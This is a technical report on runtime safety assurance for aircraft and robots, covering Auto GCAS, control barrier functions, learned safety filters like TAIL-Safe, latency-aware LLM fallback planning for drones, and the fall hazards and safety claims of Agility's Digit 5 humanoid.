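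Before the system entered service, the Air Force recorded 1,670 automatic escapes over 103 test flights without a failure. Statistically, this still allows a true failure rate of up to about one in 560. Test pilots also choose their conditions carefully, so the saves matter because they happened in real emergencies. The US Navy now plans to install the system on two of its own jet types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

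### A light aircraft is harder to protect

NASA has written a version for smaller aircraft, which can't pull 5 g. It considers three escapes instead of one: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. The extra options partly make up for the weaker manoeuvre, because the aircraft may still be able to turn away when a mountain blocks the way ahead.

*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) tested this version with a model of a Cessna 172, a common four-seat aircraft. The system prevented 98.45% of collisions in more than 60,000 simulated situations. Many of the failures happened over steep mountains, when the aircraft was flying close to the speed at which its wings stop producing enough lift.

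They then replayed over 8,000 real flights near Van Nuys airport in California to see how often the system would have intervened unnecessarily. It would have done so at least once in 34.05% of them, mostly around airports, where aircraft approach the ground deliberately. Practice landings and simulated engine failures triggered it, for example. The recordings contained only position, height and speed, so the researchers had to reconstruct the rest, and errors in the recorded height caused some of the activations. But most interventions came while the aircraft was still comfortably clear of the terrain.

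LeClair and colleagues flew another release of the software on 53 flights and found few needless activations but also critical deficiencies. Their test is weaker evidence about everyday use because it covered only 61.3 flying hours, compared with more than 3,000 in the replay.

The method depends on predicting the aircraft's escape path correctly. The system ignores terrain outside the predicted path, so it can miss a hill if the prediction is wrong. Hook and colleagues found that the prediction was usually accurate but drifted away from the aircraft's true path in left turns. The success rate was 96.61% for left turns and 98.78% for right turns.

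### A simple fallback for a complicated controller

Engineers call this general design runtime assurance. It combines a capable but unverified main controller, a simple verified fallback, and a switch that selects between them. The main controller is the pilot on the F-16, and could be a learned policy on a robot.

Lui Sha, a computer scientist, described a software version of this design, called Simplex. In a 2001 article, he gave the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller was new and highly optimised, while its secondary controller used the simpler control rules of the older 747, which had been in service for decades. The aircraft could benefit from the new software as long as it stayed within conditions that the old rules could handle.

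This design is appealing for AI because engineers need to verify only the switch, the fallback, and the sensors and brakes that these rely on. They don't have to prove anything about the learned policy. ASTM International, a standards organisation, publishes a standard for such designs in aircraft, F3269. LeClair and colleagues report that NASA wrote its software with this standard in mind.

### How much room the fallback needs

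The recoverable set $\mathcal{R}$ contains all states of a machine from which its fallback can still prevent harm. A state includes speed and direction as well as position, so a robot one metre from a wall may be in the set if it is rolling slowly but not if it is moving fast.

It isn't enough for the machine to be in the recoverable set now. The switch makes its next decision only after a time $\Delta$, and the fallback then needs a further time $\delta$ to take effect. The main controller may therefore act only if

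$$\text{Reach}(x,\ \Delta + \delta) \subseteq \mathcal{R}$$

where $\text{Reach}(x, \Delta + \delta)$ means every state the machine could get into from its present state $x$ within that time, whatever the main controller commands. If even one of these states lies outside the set, the fallback has to start now.

For example, a mobile robot drives towards a wall at 1.5 metres per second, its top speed, and can brake at 3 metres per second squared. The switch decides every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take another 0.05 to respond, so the delay is 0.15 seconds. The robot needs

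$$d = v(\Delta + \delta) + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 1.5 \times 0.15 + \frac{1.5^2}{2 \times 3} = 0.225 + 0.375 = 0.6 \text{ m}$$

At 0.7 metres from the wall, the policy is allowed to continue, because the robot has more than the 0.6 metres it needs. By the next decision, 0.1 seconds later, the robot has covered 0.15 metres and has 0.55 metres left. That is too little to continue, so the fallback starts. The robot rolls another 0.075 metres before the brakes respond and 0.375 metres while braking, and stops 0.1 metres short of the wall.

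The result depends heavily on what the engineers assume could happen.

| Assumption | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.60 m |
| The policy can speed the robot up at 2 m/s² during the delay | 0.79 m |
| A slippery floor halves the braking | 0.98 m |
| A person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s until it stops | 1.64 m |
| All three together | 3.49 m |

As its critics say, runtime assurance can make machines too cautious, because engineers add up worst cases that rarely coincide. A robot that needs three and a half metres of free floor, for example, is useless in most kitchens. Engineers can reduce the distance needed without ignoring the risks. Halving the speed in the first case cuts that distance from 0.6 metres to 0.21. A better fallback also enlarges the recoverable set, as the turning escapes do for the light aircraft.

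The reliability of the set of states treated as safe depends on how well the fallback works. Braking works for a four-wheeled robot, but a two-legged robot that stops abruptly may fall on someone.

### Rapid switching and shared sensors

The switch can also go back and forth between the policy and the brakes. Suppose the brakes respond sooner than the worst case allows for. The robot slows a little, the shorter braking distance satisfies the condition again, and the policy regains control and speeds the robot up. A moment later the brakes come on again. The robot stays within the recoverable set, but it moves towards the wall in jerks, which is bad for the motors and worse if it is carrying something that can spill.

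The usual remedy is to set a stricter condition for returning control to the policy than for taking it away. If the policy gets control back only when the robot has 0.2 metres more room than it needs, the robot in this example first slows to about 0.17 metres per second. Engineers can also require a full stop or a minimum waiting time. Auto GCAS avoids most of the problem by completing its escape manoeuvre before it returns control.

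A more serious weakness is that the main controller and the switch may rely on the same faulty sensor. If a camera freezes while a person is two metres away, the policy keeps driving and the switch keeps using two metres as the distance, even when the person is within reach. The proof that the fallback works is still correct, but it no longer applies because the person has moved. Auto GCAS similarly depends on its position measurement and terrain map, and LeClair and colleagues treat maintaining such maps as a separate safety requirement.

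Giving the switch its own sensor, such as a safety-rated laser scanner, removes much of this risk. The switch can also start the fallback whenever its data are missing or too old. Neither measure helps if braking depends on the failed part.

### Changing each command as little as possible

Switching is abrupt, since the policy has full control until the fallback takes all of it. A control barrier function instead corrects each command only as much as safety requires. Engineers define a function $h(x)$ that is positive while the machine has room to spare and zero at the limit. If the machine moves according to $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the command, then every command has to satisfy

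$$\nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. The right side is the fastest permitted loss, which is proportional to the remaining margin. The machine may therefore approach the limit quickly when it has plenty of room, but at the limit $h$ is zero and the margin may not shrink further. A small optimisation then picks the permitted command closest to the policy's, as in the fast filter described at the start of the report. The controller by Parma and colleagues for robots near people also uses a control barrier function.

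For the mobile robot, $h$ is the distance to the limit and the command is its speed $v$, so the inequality becomes $v \le \alpha h$. With $\alpha = 2$ per second, the robot may drive at its full 1.5 metres per second until it is 0.75 metres from the limit, at 1 metre per second when it is 0.5 metres away, and at 0.2 metres per second when it is 0.1 metres away. Following this rule requires a deceleration of at most 3 metres per second squared, which is the most the brakes can deliver. A larger $\alpha$ would let the robot stay at full speed for longer, but the brakes couldn't then slow it quickly enough to follow the rule, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

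If we ignore the delay, a switch would let the same robot drive at full speed until it was 0.375 metres from the limit, then stop it. The barrier function starts slowing the robot at twice that distance, but it brakes more gently, lets the robot keep working close to the limit, and causes less switching back and forth. However, the robot can get stuck if the policy keeps directing it towards the wall and the filter keeps blocking it, and many small corrections can lead a learned policy into unfamiliar conditions.

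The two approaches can work together. *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026), a master's thesis, describes a learned filter that accepts a command when the risk is low, corrects it slightly when the risk is moderate and switches to a recovery movement when a collision is likely. The filter reduced collisions in all the test tasks, and combining correction with recovery worked better than using either alone.

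### Learning the boundary from simulated failures

A control barrier function needs equations for how the machine and its surroundings will move. Those equations exist for a robot rolling across a floor, but not for a policy that uses camera images to pick sweets out of a cluttered pile. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) therefore try to learn the boundary of the recoverable set from examples of failure.

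Failures on a real arm are expensive, so the researchers produce them in a virtual copy of the workspace, which takes about 20 minutes to build from 100 photographs. They move and turn the virtual objects and disturb the arm's movements. This gives about 500 runs per task, and about 40% of them fail.

TAIL-Safe scores each moment of a run by how visible the object is, how closely it resembles the training images and how well the gripper is placed to grasp it. A small network weights the three scores according to the stage of the task, because the gripper inevitably hides the object during a grasp. The result, $h$, is positive if the task still looks feasible. A second network then estimates the lowest value that $h$ will reach in the rest of the run:

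$$Q(s_t, a_t) = \min\big(h(s_t, a_t),\ \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ is the movement, and $\gamma = 0.99$ gives slightly less weight to later moments. Because the formula takes the minimum instead of the sum, many good moments in a run can't offset a bad one.

If $Q$ is negative, TAIL-Safe changes the planned movement in small steps of equal size, each in the direction that raises $Q$ fastest. It takes 2.3 steps on average and stops after ten. For this to work, Ahmed and Begum had to shape $Q$ like a hill around the successful movements. With this shaping and a limit on how steep $Q$ can be, 100% of corrections succeeded, but only 20% did without either, because the estimate was too flat.

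TAIL-Safe was tested on two tasks, picking up a particular sweet and putting an object into a bowl, with objects up to 5 centimetres and 30 degrees away from their usual positions. The policy alone succeeded in 20 to 25% of runs. With TAIL-Safe, it succeeded in all 200 simulated and 50 real runs for each task. The improvement is too large to be chance, though 50 successes out of 50 are still consistent with a true success rate of about 94%. The exact figures for the policy alone are also somewhat doubtful, because 25.0% of 50 runs would be 12.5 runs.

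The arm receives 20 commands a second, and checking and correcting each one takes 2.8 milliseconds. Ahmed and Begum's project page gives a rate of 350 loops a second, but the paper presents this as a rate the check could reach. The program that finds objects in the images runs only ten times a second, so a faster check would mostly reuse old information.

The system's warning time is less clear. The paper reports that it detects trouble 410 milliseconds ahead in one place and 23 milliseconds before failure in another. The arm in the earlier example needs 250 milliseconds to brake, so it could stop in time with the first figure but not with the second.

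### Why a learned boundary is no proof

In their conference abstract, Ahmed and Begum describe a set of states from which the policy is "guaranteed to succeed", but in the full paper they claim only that it "empirically succeeds" there. A guarantee would require a proof that covers every state in the set, whereas training covers only the states that occurred in the simulated runs.

Ahmed and Begum limit the change in $Q$ to at most 2.5 per unit of movement. If $Q$ is 0.1 for one movement, it therefore stays positive for all movements within 0.04 units of that movement. This guarantee covers only the network's estimate, which can be wrong even when it changes smoothly. In 8% of the grasps that failed on the real arm, the virtual copy had predicted success. In the paper, the researchers call the predictions unreliable beyond the tested displacements, although they report on the project page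 that the system flagged every extreme scene they tried.

On test data, TAIL-Safe rated 0.84% of unsafe states as safe. If a robot got into an unsafe state once an hour and every such error led to an accident, it would have an accident about every 119 hours, whereas performance level d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. TAIL-Safe also rated safe states as unsafe in 1.58% of cases, which matters less because an unnecessary correction only nudges the arm.

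The comparison with other methods also somewhat favours TAIL-Safe, because success was measured using its own $Q$. A learned barrier function recognised unsafe states almost as well as TAIL-Safe, with an AUROC of 0.987, but only 6.9% of its corrections counted as successful. The result for a detector that compares five separately trained copies of the policy is more convincing. It did hardly better than chance, because the copies tended to agree on the same wrong movement.

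TAIL-Safe and the policy also share the arm's wrist camera, so a frozen image could mislead both. Like the failure detectors, TAIL-Safe evaluates only the task, and none of its three scores reflects a person's hand beside the sweets. Near people, the arm would still need a separate sensor and a verified stop. The stop could also take over when ten correction steps aren't enough.

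## Keeping a safe option open while a slow model reasons

Auto GCAS can wait until the last moment because its escape is always nearly the same. Other dangers require choosing between fallbacks based on what is happening in the scene. For example, a delivery drone's landing pad may be where it should be but covered in burning debris. The flight controls still work and could land the drone there. A large language model given a description of the scene can work out that the drone should land in a nearby field instead, but this may take several seconds, during which the drone keeps moving.

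*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a design that accounts for the time a slow model takes to reason. When a fast detector flags something unusual, a slower language model chooses a fallback. Until it does, the drone makes only movements that keep its fallbacks possible. Co-author Agia also developed Sentinel, whose slow model checks only for failures that don't need an immediate response.

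### A fast detector and a slow judge

On the real drone, a program lists the objects the camera sees and where they are, such as a drill on the ground. A small language model turns this list into an embedding, a series of numbers that comes out similar for descriptions with similar meanings. The detector compares the new embedding $e_t$ with stored embeddings $e_i$ from normal flights:

$$s(e_t) = -\max_i \frac{e_i \cdot e_t}{\lVert e_i \rVert\, \lVert e_t \rVert}$$

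The score is close to −1 if the drone has seen something very similar before, and higher if it hasn't. A score above a threshold raises the alarm. The whole check takes about 53 milliseconds on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots.

The detector has an advantage because it uses information about what is normal for this particular machine. It correctly classified 93% of written scenarios for an air taxi, compared with 86% for GPT-4, a much larger OpenAI model that reasoned about each object in turn.

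An alarm means only that the scene is unusual, and some unusual scenes are harmless, such as a keyboard lying on the ground. The slow model therefore receives the description and a list of fallbacks, and either selects one or lets the drone continue. In the air-taxi scenarios, GPT-4 chose a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. The faster GPT-3.5 chose one in 82% of the dangerous cases and 28% of the harmless ones.

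### Planning with the delay

Each fallback leads to a recovery region, where the drone can stay safely for as long as necessary. The planner keeps recalculating a route to the goal and a route to each region. Suppose the slow model needs at most $K$ planning steps and a plan is $T$ steps long. If $u^i$ are the commands and $x^i$ the positions and speeds in the plan for fallback $i$, the plans must satisfy

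$$u^i_{t+k} = u^j_{t+k} \ \text{ for } k = 0, \dots, K, \qquad x^i_{t+T+1} \in \mathcal{X}^i_R$$

for all fallbacks $i$ and $j$ that the planner is keeping open. The first condition makes the plans identical until the answer is due, so the drone can begin all of them at once without knowing which one it will need. The second makes each plan end in its recovery region $\mathcal{X}^i_R$. This is the test for the recoverable set with the model's answer time added to the delay, except that several fallbacks have to pass it.

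Before an alarm, only the next command on the route to the goal has to match the fallback plans, so the drone can fly fairly normally. After an alarm, the drone follows the part that the plans share. Nobody programs it to slow down, but doing so is usually the easiest way to keep two landing sites within reach.

A longer delay leaves less time for the plans to separate. With a four-second plan and a 1.5-second delay, the drone has 2.5 seconds to reach whichever region the model picks. If the model needs all four seconds, the plans have no time to separate, so the model has no options to choose between.

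### Simulated and real flights

Sinha and colleagues compared three planners in 500 simulated flights. In each flight, a danger appeared at a random moment and the slow model answered within 1.5 seconds.

| Planner | Reached the region the model chose |
|---|---|
| Plans a fallback only once the answer arrives | 15% |
| Keeps fallbacks possible but ignores the delay | 23% |
| Keeps fallbacks possible until the answer is due | 100% |

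The second planner shows why the delay matters. In one flight, two grassy areas were within reach when the alarm came. The drone kept flying while the model reasoned, and by the time the model selected a landing on the grass, the drone could no longer get there and crash-landed.

The 100% success rate follows from the design, because no simulated answer took longer than the planner allowed. A flight also counted as a success even if the model had chosen poorly.

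The researchers took the 1.5-second figure from an earlier report on GPT-4. When they timed GPT-4 themselves with step-by-step reasoning, it averaged 18.9 seconds. For the real drone they used GPT-3.5 instead, accepting its weaker judgement. They sent it 500 queries over the internet. Each answer took 3.1 seconds on average, and they set $K$ to 4.3 seconds, which was long enough for 95% of the answers to arrive.

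The real drone flew at less than one metre per second and had to land on a red box. When another drone was already on the box, it diverted to a blue one. When both were occupied, it flew to a holding area and hovered. An unfamiliar keyboard made it slow down, wait for the model's answer and then continue. Every answer arrived in time, but there were only a few demonstrations.

### How the delay limits speed

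A drone flying at 5 metres per second covers 10 metres while it waits two seconds for an answer from the model. If its landing pad is on fire and 10 metres away when the alarm comes, the drone will be above the fire by the time it receives the instruction to land elsewhere. To avoid this, it has to slow down beforehand, or stop and hover as soon as it sends the query.

The earlier stopping-distance formula, with the model's delay $K$ (now in seconds) as the reaction time, can be solved for the highest speed at which the drone can wait for the answer and still brake at a rate $a$ within a free distance $d$:

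$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{a^2K^2 + 2ad} - aK$$

The table assumes braking at 5 metres per second squared.

| Answer takes | Top speed with 10 m free | Top speed with 2 m free |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 9.5 m/s | 4.0 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 7.8 m/s | 2.6 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 5.0 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| 2 s | 4.1 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 4.3 s | 2.2 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 18.9 s | 0.5 m/s | 0.1 m/s |

For long delays, the permissible speed is roughly the free distance divided by the delay, so better brakes hardly help.

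The same applies on the ground. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that drives at 1.2 metres per second, starts braking after a delay of 0.25 seconds and slows at 1.6 metres per second squared. It needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a margin of 20 centimetres. If a model that takes two seconds had to approve its movements, the robot would need 3.05 metres, or would have to drive at 0.36 metres per second to stop within the original distance.

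Stopping first avoids this problem. The drone flying at 5 metres per second stops in one second, over 2.5 metres, and can then hover while the model reasons. But an aeroplane can't hover, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash.

False alarms also add to the waiting. In most of their tests, Sinha and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of normal scenes would exceed it. At ten independent checks a second, the detector would raise a false alarm about every two seconds of flight. If the drone waited 3.1 seconds after each one, it would spend about 60% of its time waiting. The share would be lower in practice because successive images are similar. The researchers also suggest that the detector could learn from the slow model's answers, so that the same keyboard doesn't trigger it twice.

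### Measured delays

Robot models in 2026 vary widely in speed. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 VLA models on two computers small enough to fit on a robot. On a Jetson AGX Thor, the successor to the Orin, the typical delay ranged from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds. On a comparable AMD computer, the slowest model took 17.9 seconds.

The number of parameters explained at most 15% of this variation. The number of steps a model needs to produce its movements matters more. The slowest model on the Jetson, VLA-0, writes its plan as 208 fragments of text, one after another, and carries out only the first of eight planned movements before it writes a new plan. Models that reason in words before they act spend about 91% of their time reasoning.

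The table compares these results with others, including those of *LiteVLA-H* (2026), a small model that can either give a drone a movement command or describe the scene, and of a model from *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026).

| Model | Where it runs | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| LiteVLA-H, movement command | Jetson AGX Orin | 51 ms |
| LiteVLA-H, one to three sentences | Jetson AGX Orin | 150 to 165 ms |
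| X-VLA | Jetson AGX Thor | 77 ms |
| π0.5, without optimisation | Jetson AGX Thor | 318 ms |
| π0.5, fully optimised | Jetson AGX Thor | 44 ms |
| Rover docking model | Desktop graphics card | 225 ms |
| VLA-0 | Jetson AGX Thor | 6.3 s |
| GPT-3.5 with reasoning (2024) | Over the internet | 3.1 s, 95% within 4.3 s |
| GPT-4 with reasoning (2024) | Over the internet | 18.9 s |

A model no longer has to take seconds to give a short answer in words, although describing a scene in two sentences is easier than choosing between fallbacks. Optimisation reduces the delay a lot, but Xu and colleagues could apply its most effective form to only two of the 18 models. One optimisation step also changed π0.5's output and could flip a command to the gripper, so a faster version of a model needs its own safety tests.

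Most of these figures are medians or averages, but $K$ has to cover the slowest answer. In four of the configurations Xu and colleagues timed, the amount of text written depends on the scene, and the delays varied by 12 to 122% over 24 images from a single run. This is a problem for a slow judge, because it has to answer when a scene is unusual, which is probably also when it has the most to write.

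Running the model in a data centre shortens the computing time. *Cross-Platform Scaling of Vision-Language-Action Models from Edge to Cloud GPUs* (2025) found that a data-centre graphics card was roughly ten times faster than the Orin. If a model takes 500 milliseconds on the robot and 50 in the data centre, sending the pictures to the data centre saves time as long as the network adds less than 450 milliseconds. But the network delay varies, and a robot in a lift or a cellar may lose its connection.

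### Several movements from one picture

A robot's reaction time also depends on how many planned movements it carries out before it looks again. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, work this out for a robot that computes its next plan while it is still carrying out the last one. If computing takes $t_{\text{infer}}$ and the robot carries out $s$ movements of length $\Delta t$ from each plan, then

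$$t_{\text{infer}} \le t_{\text{react}} \le t_{\text{infer}} + s\,\Delta t$$

The upper limit applies when something happens just after the robot takes a picture. A robot that stands still while it computes can take $t_{\text{infer}}$ longer to react.

Lu and colleagues found that π0.5 took 80 milliseconds on a fast graphics card and 303 milliseconds on an ordinary one. The table applies their formula to a robot that makes 30 movements a second.

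| Computing time | Movements per plan | Average reaction | Longest reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 3 | 0.13 s | 0.18 s |
| 80 ms | 50 | 0.91 s | 1.75 s |
| 303 ms | 10 | 0.47 s | 0.64 s |
| 303 ms | 50 | 1.14 s | 1.97 s |

With 50 movements per plan, a computer nearly four times as fast shortens the longest reaction time by only 11%. A person walks more than three metres in 1.97 seconds. The 1.97-second figure is optimistic, because the formula treats computing time as constant and leaves out the time the robot takes to stop once it begins to respond.

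Lu and colleagues shorten the wait by having the model finish the first movement before the rest of the plan. On the ordinary graphics card, this cut X-VLA's average reaction time from 600 to 229 milliseconds. In *Leave No Observation Behind*, Matsuo and Iwasawa (2025) add a small network that corrects every movement using the latest picture. On simulated tasks with moving objects, the success rate was 23 percentage points higher than with an established method for smoothing the change between plans.

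Another method, *VLASH* (2025), uses the robot's own commands to calculate where the robot will be when the new plan begins, and plans from there. This calculation doesn't predict where a person will be by then.

### When the answer comes late or never

The guarantee by Sinha and colleagues holds only if the answer arrives within $K$. They set $K$ so that one query in 20 took longer, so a robot making 20 queries a day could expect about one late answer a day. They leave open how the drone should choose a fallback when time runs out.

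The plans separate after $K$ steps, and the machine then has to commit to one of them, whether or not the slow model has answered. Engineers therefore need to pick a default in advance, and the planner has to keep it possible at all times. The default can't depend on the network or the slow model. The drone, for example, could hover in the holding area and land there before the battery runs low. If the connection is already down, the drone should start the default immediately instead of waiting until the plans separate.

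An answer that arrives after the deadline is based on outdated observations, and the fallback it recommends may no longer be possible. The machine should ignore the late answer, or at least check the fallback again as if it were a new proposal. The same deadline applies when a person makes the decision instead of a model.

### Dangers the design cannot handle

If the fast detector misses a danger, the system never queries the slow model. Sinha and colleagues tested the fast detector in a driving simulator with misleading objects, such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. The small language model used on the real drone recognised only 69% of the dangerous scenes, even with a perfect list of the objects in view. A larger one recognised 95%, but it takes 320 milliseconds on the Orin instead of 28. With lists from a real object detector, which sometimes missed objects or reported ones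 that weren't there, even the larger model classified only about 70% of scenes correctly.

The two stages' errors also compound. If the detector catches 69% of dangers and GPT-3.5 judges 82% of those correctly, the drone responds properly to about 57% of dangers. The larger detector and GPT-4 would reach about 85%, but GPT-4 takes 18.9 seconds. These percentages are only a rough guide because they come from different tests and old models. Newer models should do better, but the trade-off between speed and judgement is likely to remain.

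Like the failure detectors, this one can miss dangers that resemble normal scenes. The researchers give the example of a flock of birds, which it could miss because the flock's description is close to that of a single bird, and an air taxi often meets single birds.

The design also needs fallbacks that remain safe while the model is reasoning. The mathematical guarantee is that at least one will stay reachable, but the slow model may reject that one. The guarantee also requires that the recovery regions don't change, but in 4.3 seconds a person can walk almost seven metres, far enough to be standing on the landing site when the drone arrives.

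A robot close to people often has no time to consult a language model before acting. In the earlier example of an arm and a person approaching each other, the decision to stop has to come within about 115 milliseconds. Even a fast language model takes longer than that, and braking is the only movement that is safe in the meantime. The arm therefore has to stop first, and the model can decide only what the arm does next, such as backing away, letting go or resuming its work.

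## Agility's Digit 5: a humanoid robot that cannot simply cut its power

A robot arm bolted to the floor can stop before assessing a possible danger, because it stays in place when the power goes off. A two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance, so it falls without power. Digit 5, a humanoid robot for warehouses and factories from the American company Agility Robotics, weighs 129 kilograms and is 1.81 metres tall, according to the technology site techAU.

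Stop category 0 cuts the power at once, which replaces the original danger with the danger of a fall. Michele Silva, a safety engineer quoted in a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in July 2026, warns that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". Category 1 can end safely if the robot uses its last seconds of power to get into a posture that needs none, such as sitting. Category 2 keeps the robot standing, but only while the battery, motors and balancing software all work.

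### How fast and how far it falls

A simple estimate treats the robot as a stiff, uniform rod of length $L$ that pivots on its feet without slipping. If the rod leans at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical, gravity tips it over with an angular acceleration of

$$\ddot{\theta} = \frac{3g}{2L}\,\sin\theta$$

A perfectly upright rod would in theory balance forever, so the duration of the fall depends on the angle $\theta_0$ at which it starts. From rest, the rod reaches the floor after

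$$t = \int_{\theta_0}^{\pi/2} \frac{d\theta}{\sqrt{\frac{3g}{L}\,(\cos\theta_0 - \cos\theta)}}$$

For a length of 1.81 metres, this gives the following times. The last row assumes the robot is upright but its body is already moving forward at walking pace.

| When the power goes off | Time until the head hits the floor |
|---|---|
| Standing, leaning by 1 degree | 1.8 s |
| Standing, leaning by 5 degrees | 1.3 s |
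| Standing, leaning by 10 degrees | 1.0 s |
| Walking at 1 m/s | 0.75 s |

The head lands 1.81 metres from the feet at about 7.3 metres per second, or 26 kilometres per hour. Since the robot can fall in any direction, it endangers a circle of about 10 square metres. With its arms raised, Digit 5 can reach 2.2 metres high, which expands the circle to about 15 square metres. If the robot is leaning by 5 degrees, someone standing right beside it would need 1.1 seconds to walk out of the smaller circle, which leaves less than 0.2 seconds to notice the fall.

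Unlike a stiff rod, a real robot has knees that may buckle when the motors lose power. The body would then drop more steeply and land closer to where the robot stood, but sooner. If the middle of the body fell freely from 0.9 metres, it would hit the floor after 0.43 seconds. Friction in the joints would slow the collapse, but only a test could show by how much.

Rodney Brooks, the founder of the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, keeps ten feet (three metres) away from walking robots. Briefly's *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots*, a summary of an Ars Technica article, attributes this to a Digit falling near him. By the estimate above, that distance leaves about 1.2 metres to spare.

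### Earlier Digits worked behind barriers

Agility Robotics learned about this problem partly from its own mistakes. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, its third-generation robot at first had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell over when communication with that controller failed.

Stopping when the signal is lost is good practice for a robot arm, because it prevents a broken cable from leaving the arm running unsupervised. But the same rule made a balancing robot fall when there was a network fault.

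Agility then moved the safety controller into the robot, as a dedicated industrial computer that steps in if the main software makes a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered after someone presses the emergency stop until the robot can stop gently without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The same stop applies when communication fails. The onboard controller provides safety functions that meet performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*.

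Even so, Agility did not consider this enough to protect people nearby, and it kept every Digit at customers' sites behind physical barriers. A barrier that is strong enough and far enough away can contain even a falling robot, but it takes up space. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, says that nobody can surround each of 150 robots with a "10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If he means feet, 150 such cells would cover about 2,800 square metres.

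### What Agility announced for Digit 5

Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 as a robot that can work in the same space as people, at a safe distance and without barriers, which the company calls "cooperative safety". The robot uses cameras or similar sensors and AI software to detect people, then moves out of the way, stops or sits down. It also announces its movements with lights and sounds. techAU reports that a separate safety controller triggers these responses when somebody gets too close.

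According to TecnoAndroid's Italian report, *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, the robot may sit down when a person comes very close, and moves aside or stands still when it detects someone further away. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, contrasts this with a robot that switches off and needs a restart. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

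Agility's chief executive describes something slightly different in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*. By her company's definition, the robot recognises a human and then switches off parts of itself. Cutting power to the arms while the legs keep balancing would prevent a blow from a gripper but not a fall. If the arms were holding a 22-kilogram box, letting them drop suddenly could help cause a fall.

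These are the company's claims about a product that no customer has yet received. Agility plans early access for the first half of 2027 and general availability by the end of that year. Neither its account of its safety work nor the launch coverage gives an independent certificate, a response time, a detection range or the share of people the sensors miss. Velagapudi would say only that the sensors are of several "vision-based" types. InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026), a Russian-language report, puts the motor controls at about 1,000 operations a second. That figure does not give the robot's response time, because the motors could receive a new command every millisecond even if the software took a second to find a person.

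Some related announcements sound like certificates but cover other things:

- NVIDIA, which supplies the computer and safety software for Digit 5, reports that six certification companies recognise its inspection laboratory as part of their process. Recognising a laboratory doesn't approve a robot.
- An earlier Digit passed a safety inspection at one customer's site in November 2025. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* (2025) mentions checks for mechanical, shock and interaction hazards, but Digits still worked behind barriers then.
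- Performance level d applied to the safety controller of the earlier robot, which had no function for detecting people.

Agility's robots have not yet run long enough for operating experience alone to demonstrate performance level d, which would take about three million hours without a failure. Claims Journal reports more than 65,000 hours of operation, all of it before Digit 5. Even if no robot had fallen in that time, the true rate could be as high as one fall in about 22,000 hours.

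Detecting people may be the hardest part to certify because it relies on AI. Agility acknowledges this and wants to measure how often its models fail and why, and to keep checking them in use, since their performance can drift as conditions change. If the software misses someone, the separate controller won't respond to that person, however reliable it is. Bricher and Müller found that detection failed for certain poses, and people in warehouses often bend, kneel or are half hidden behind shelves.

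### Stepping aside, standing still or sitting down

The right response depends on how long each one takes. Agility has not given these times, so this example assumes them. Digit 5 and a person are walking towards each other in an aisle, the robot at 1 metre per second and the person at 1.6. Digit 5 needs 0.3 seconds to detect the person and choose a response, and another 0.6 to stop walking. By then it has moved 0.6 metres forward.

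Sitting takes longer, because the robot first has to stop and then lower its body. If it lowers its hips by a distance $d$, speeding up for the first half and slowing down for the second at a rate $a$, this takes

$$t = 2\sqrt{\frac{d}{a}}$$

Lowering itself half a metre at 2 metres per second squared takes the robot one second, so it is seated 1.9 seconds after the person comes into view. Stepping aside takes four half-second steps, or 2.3 seconds including detection, and again carries the robot 0.6 metres forward.

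| Distance at first | Person reaches the robot after | Standing still (0.9 s) | Sitting (1.9 s) | Stepping aside (2.3 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 2.75 s | In time | In time | In time |
| 2.5 m | 1.2 s | In time | Too late | Too late |
| 1 m | 0.4 s | Too late | Too late | Too late |

At five metres, stepping aside is the most useful response if the aisle is wide enough, because the robot and the person can both carry on. But it leaves only 0.45 seconds to spare, so if detection took half a second longer, the person would arrive before the robot was out of the way. The robot also has to know what is beside and behind it, or it may step into another worker while avoiding the first.

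At 2.5 metres, the robot can only stand still. The person can then walk around it, or at worst bump into a robot that isn't moving.

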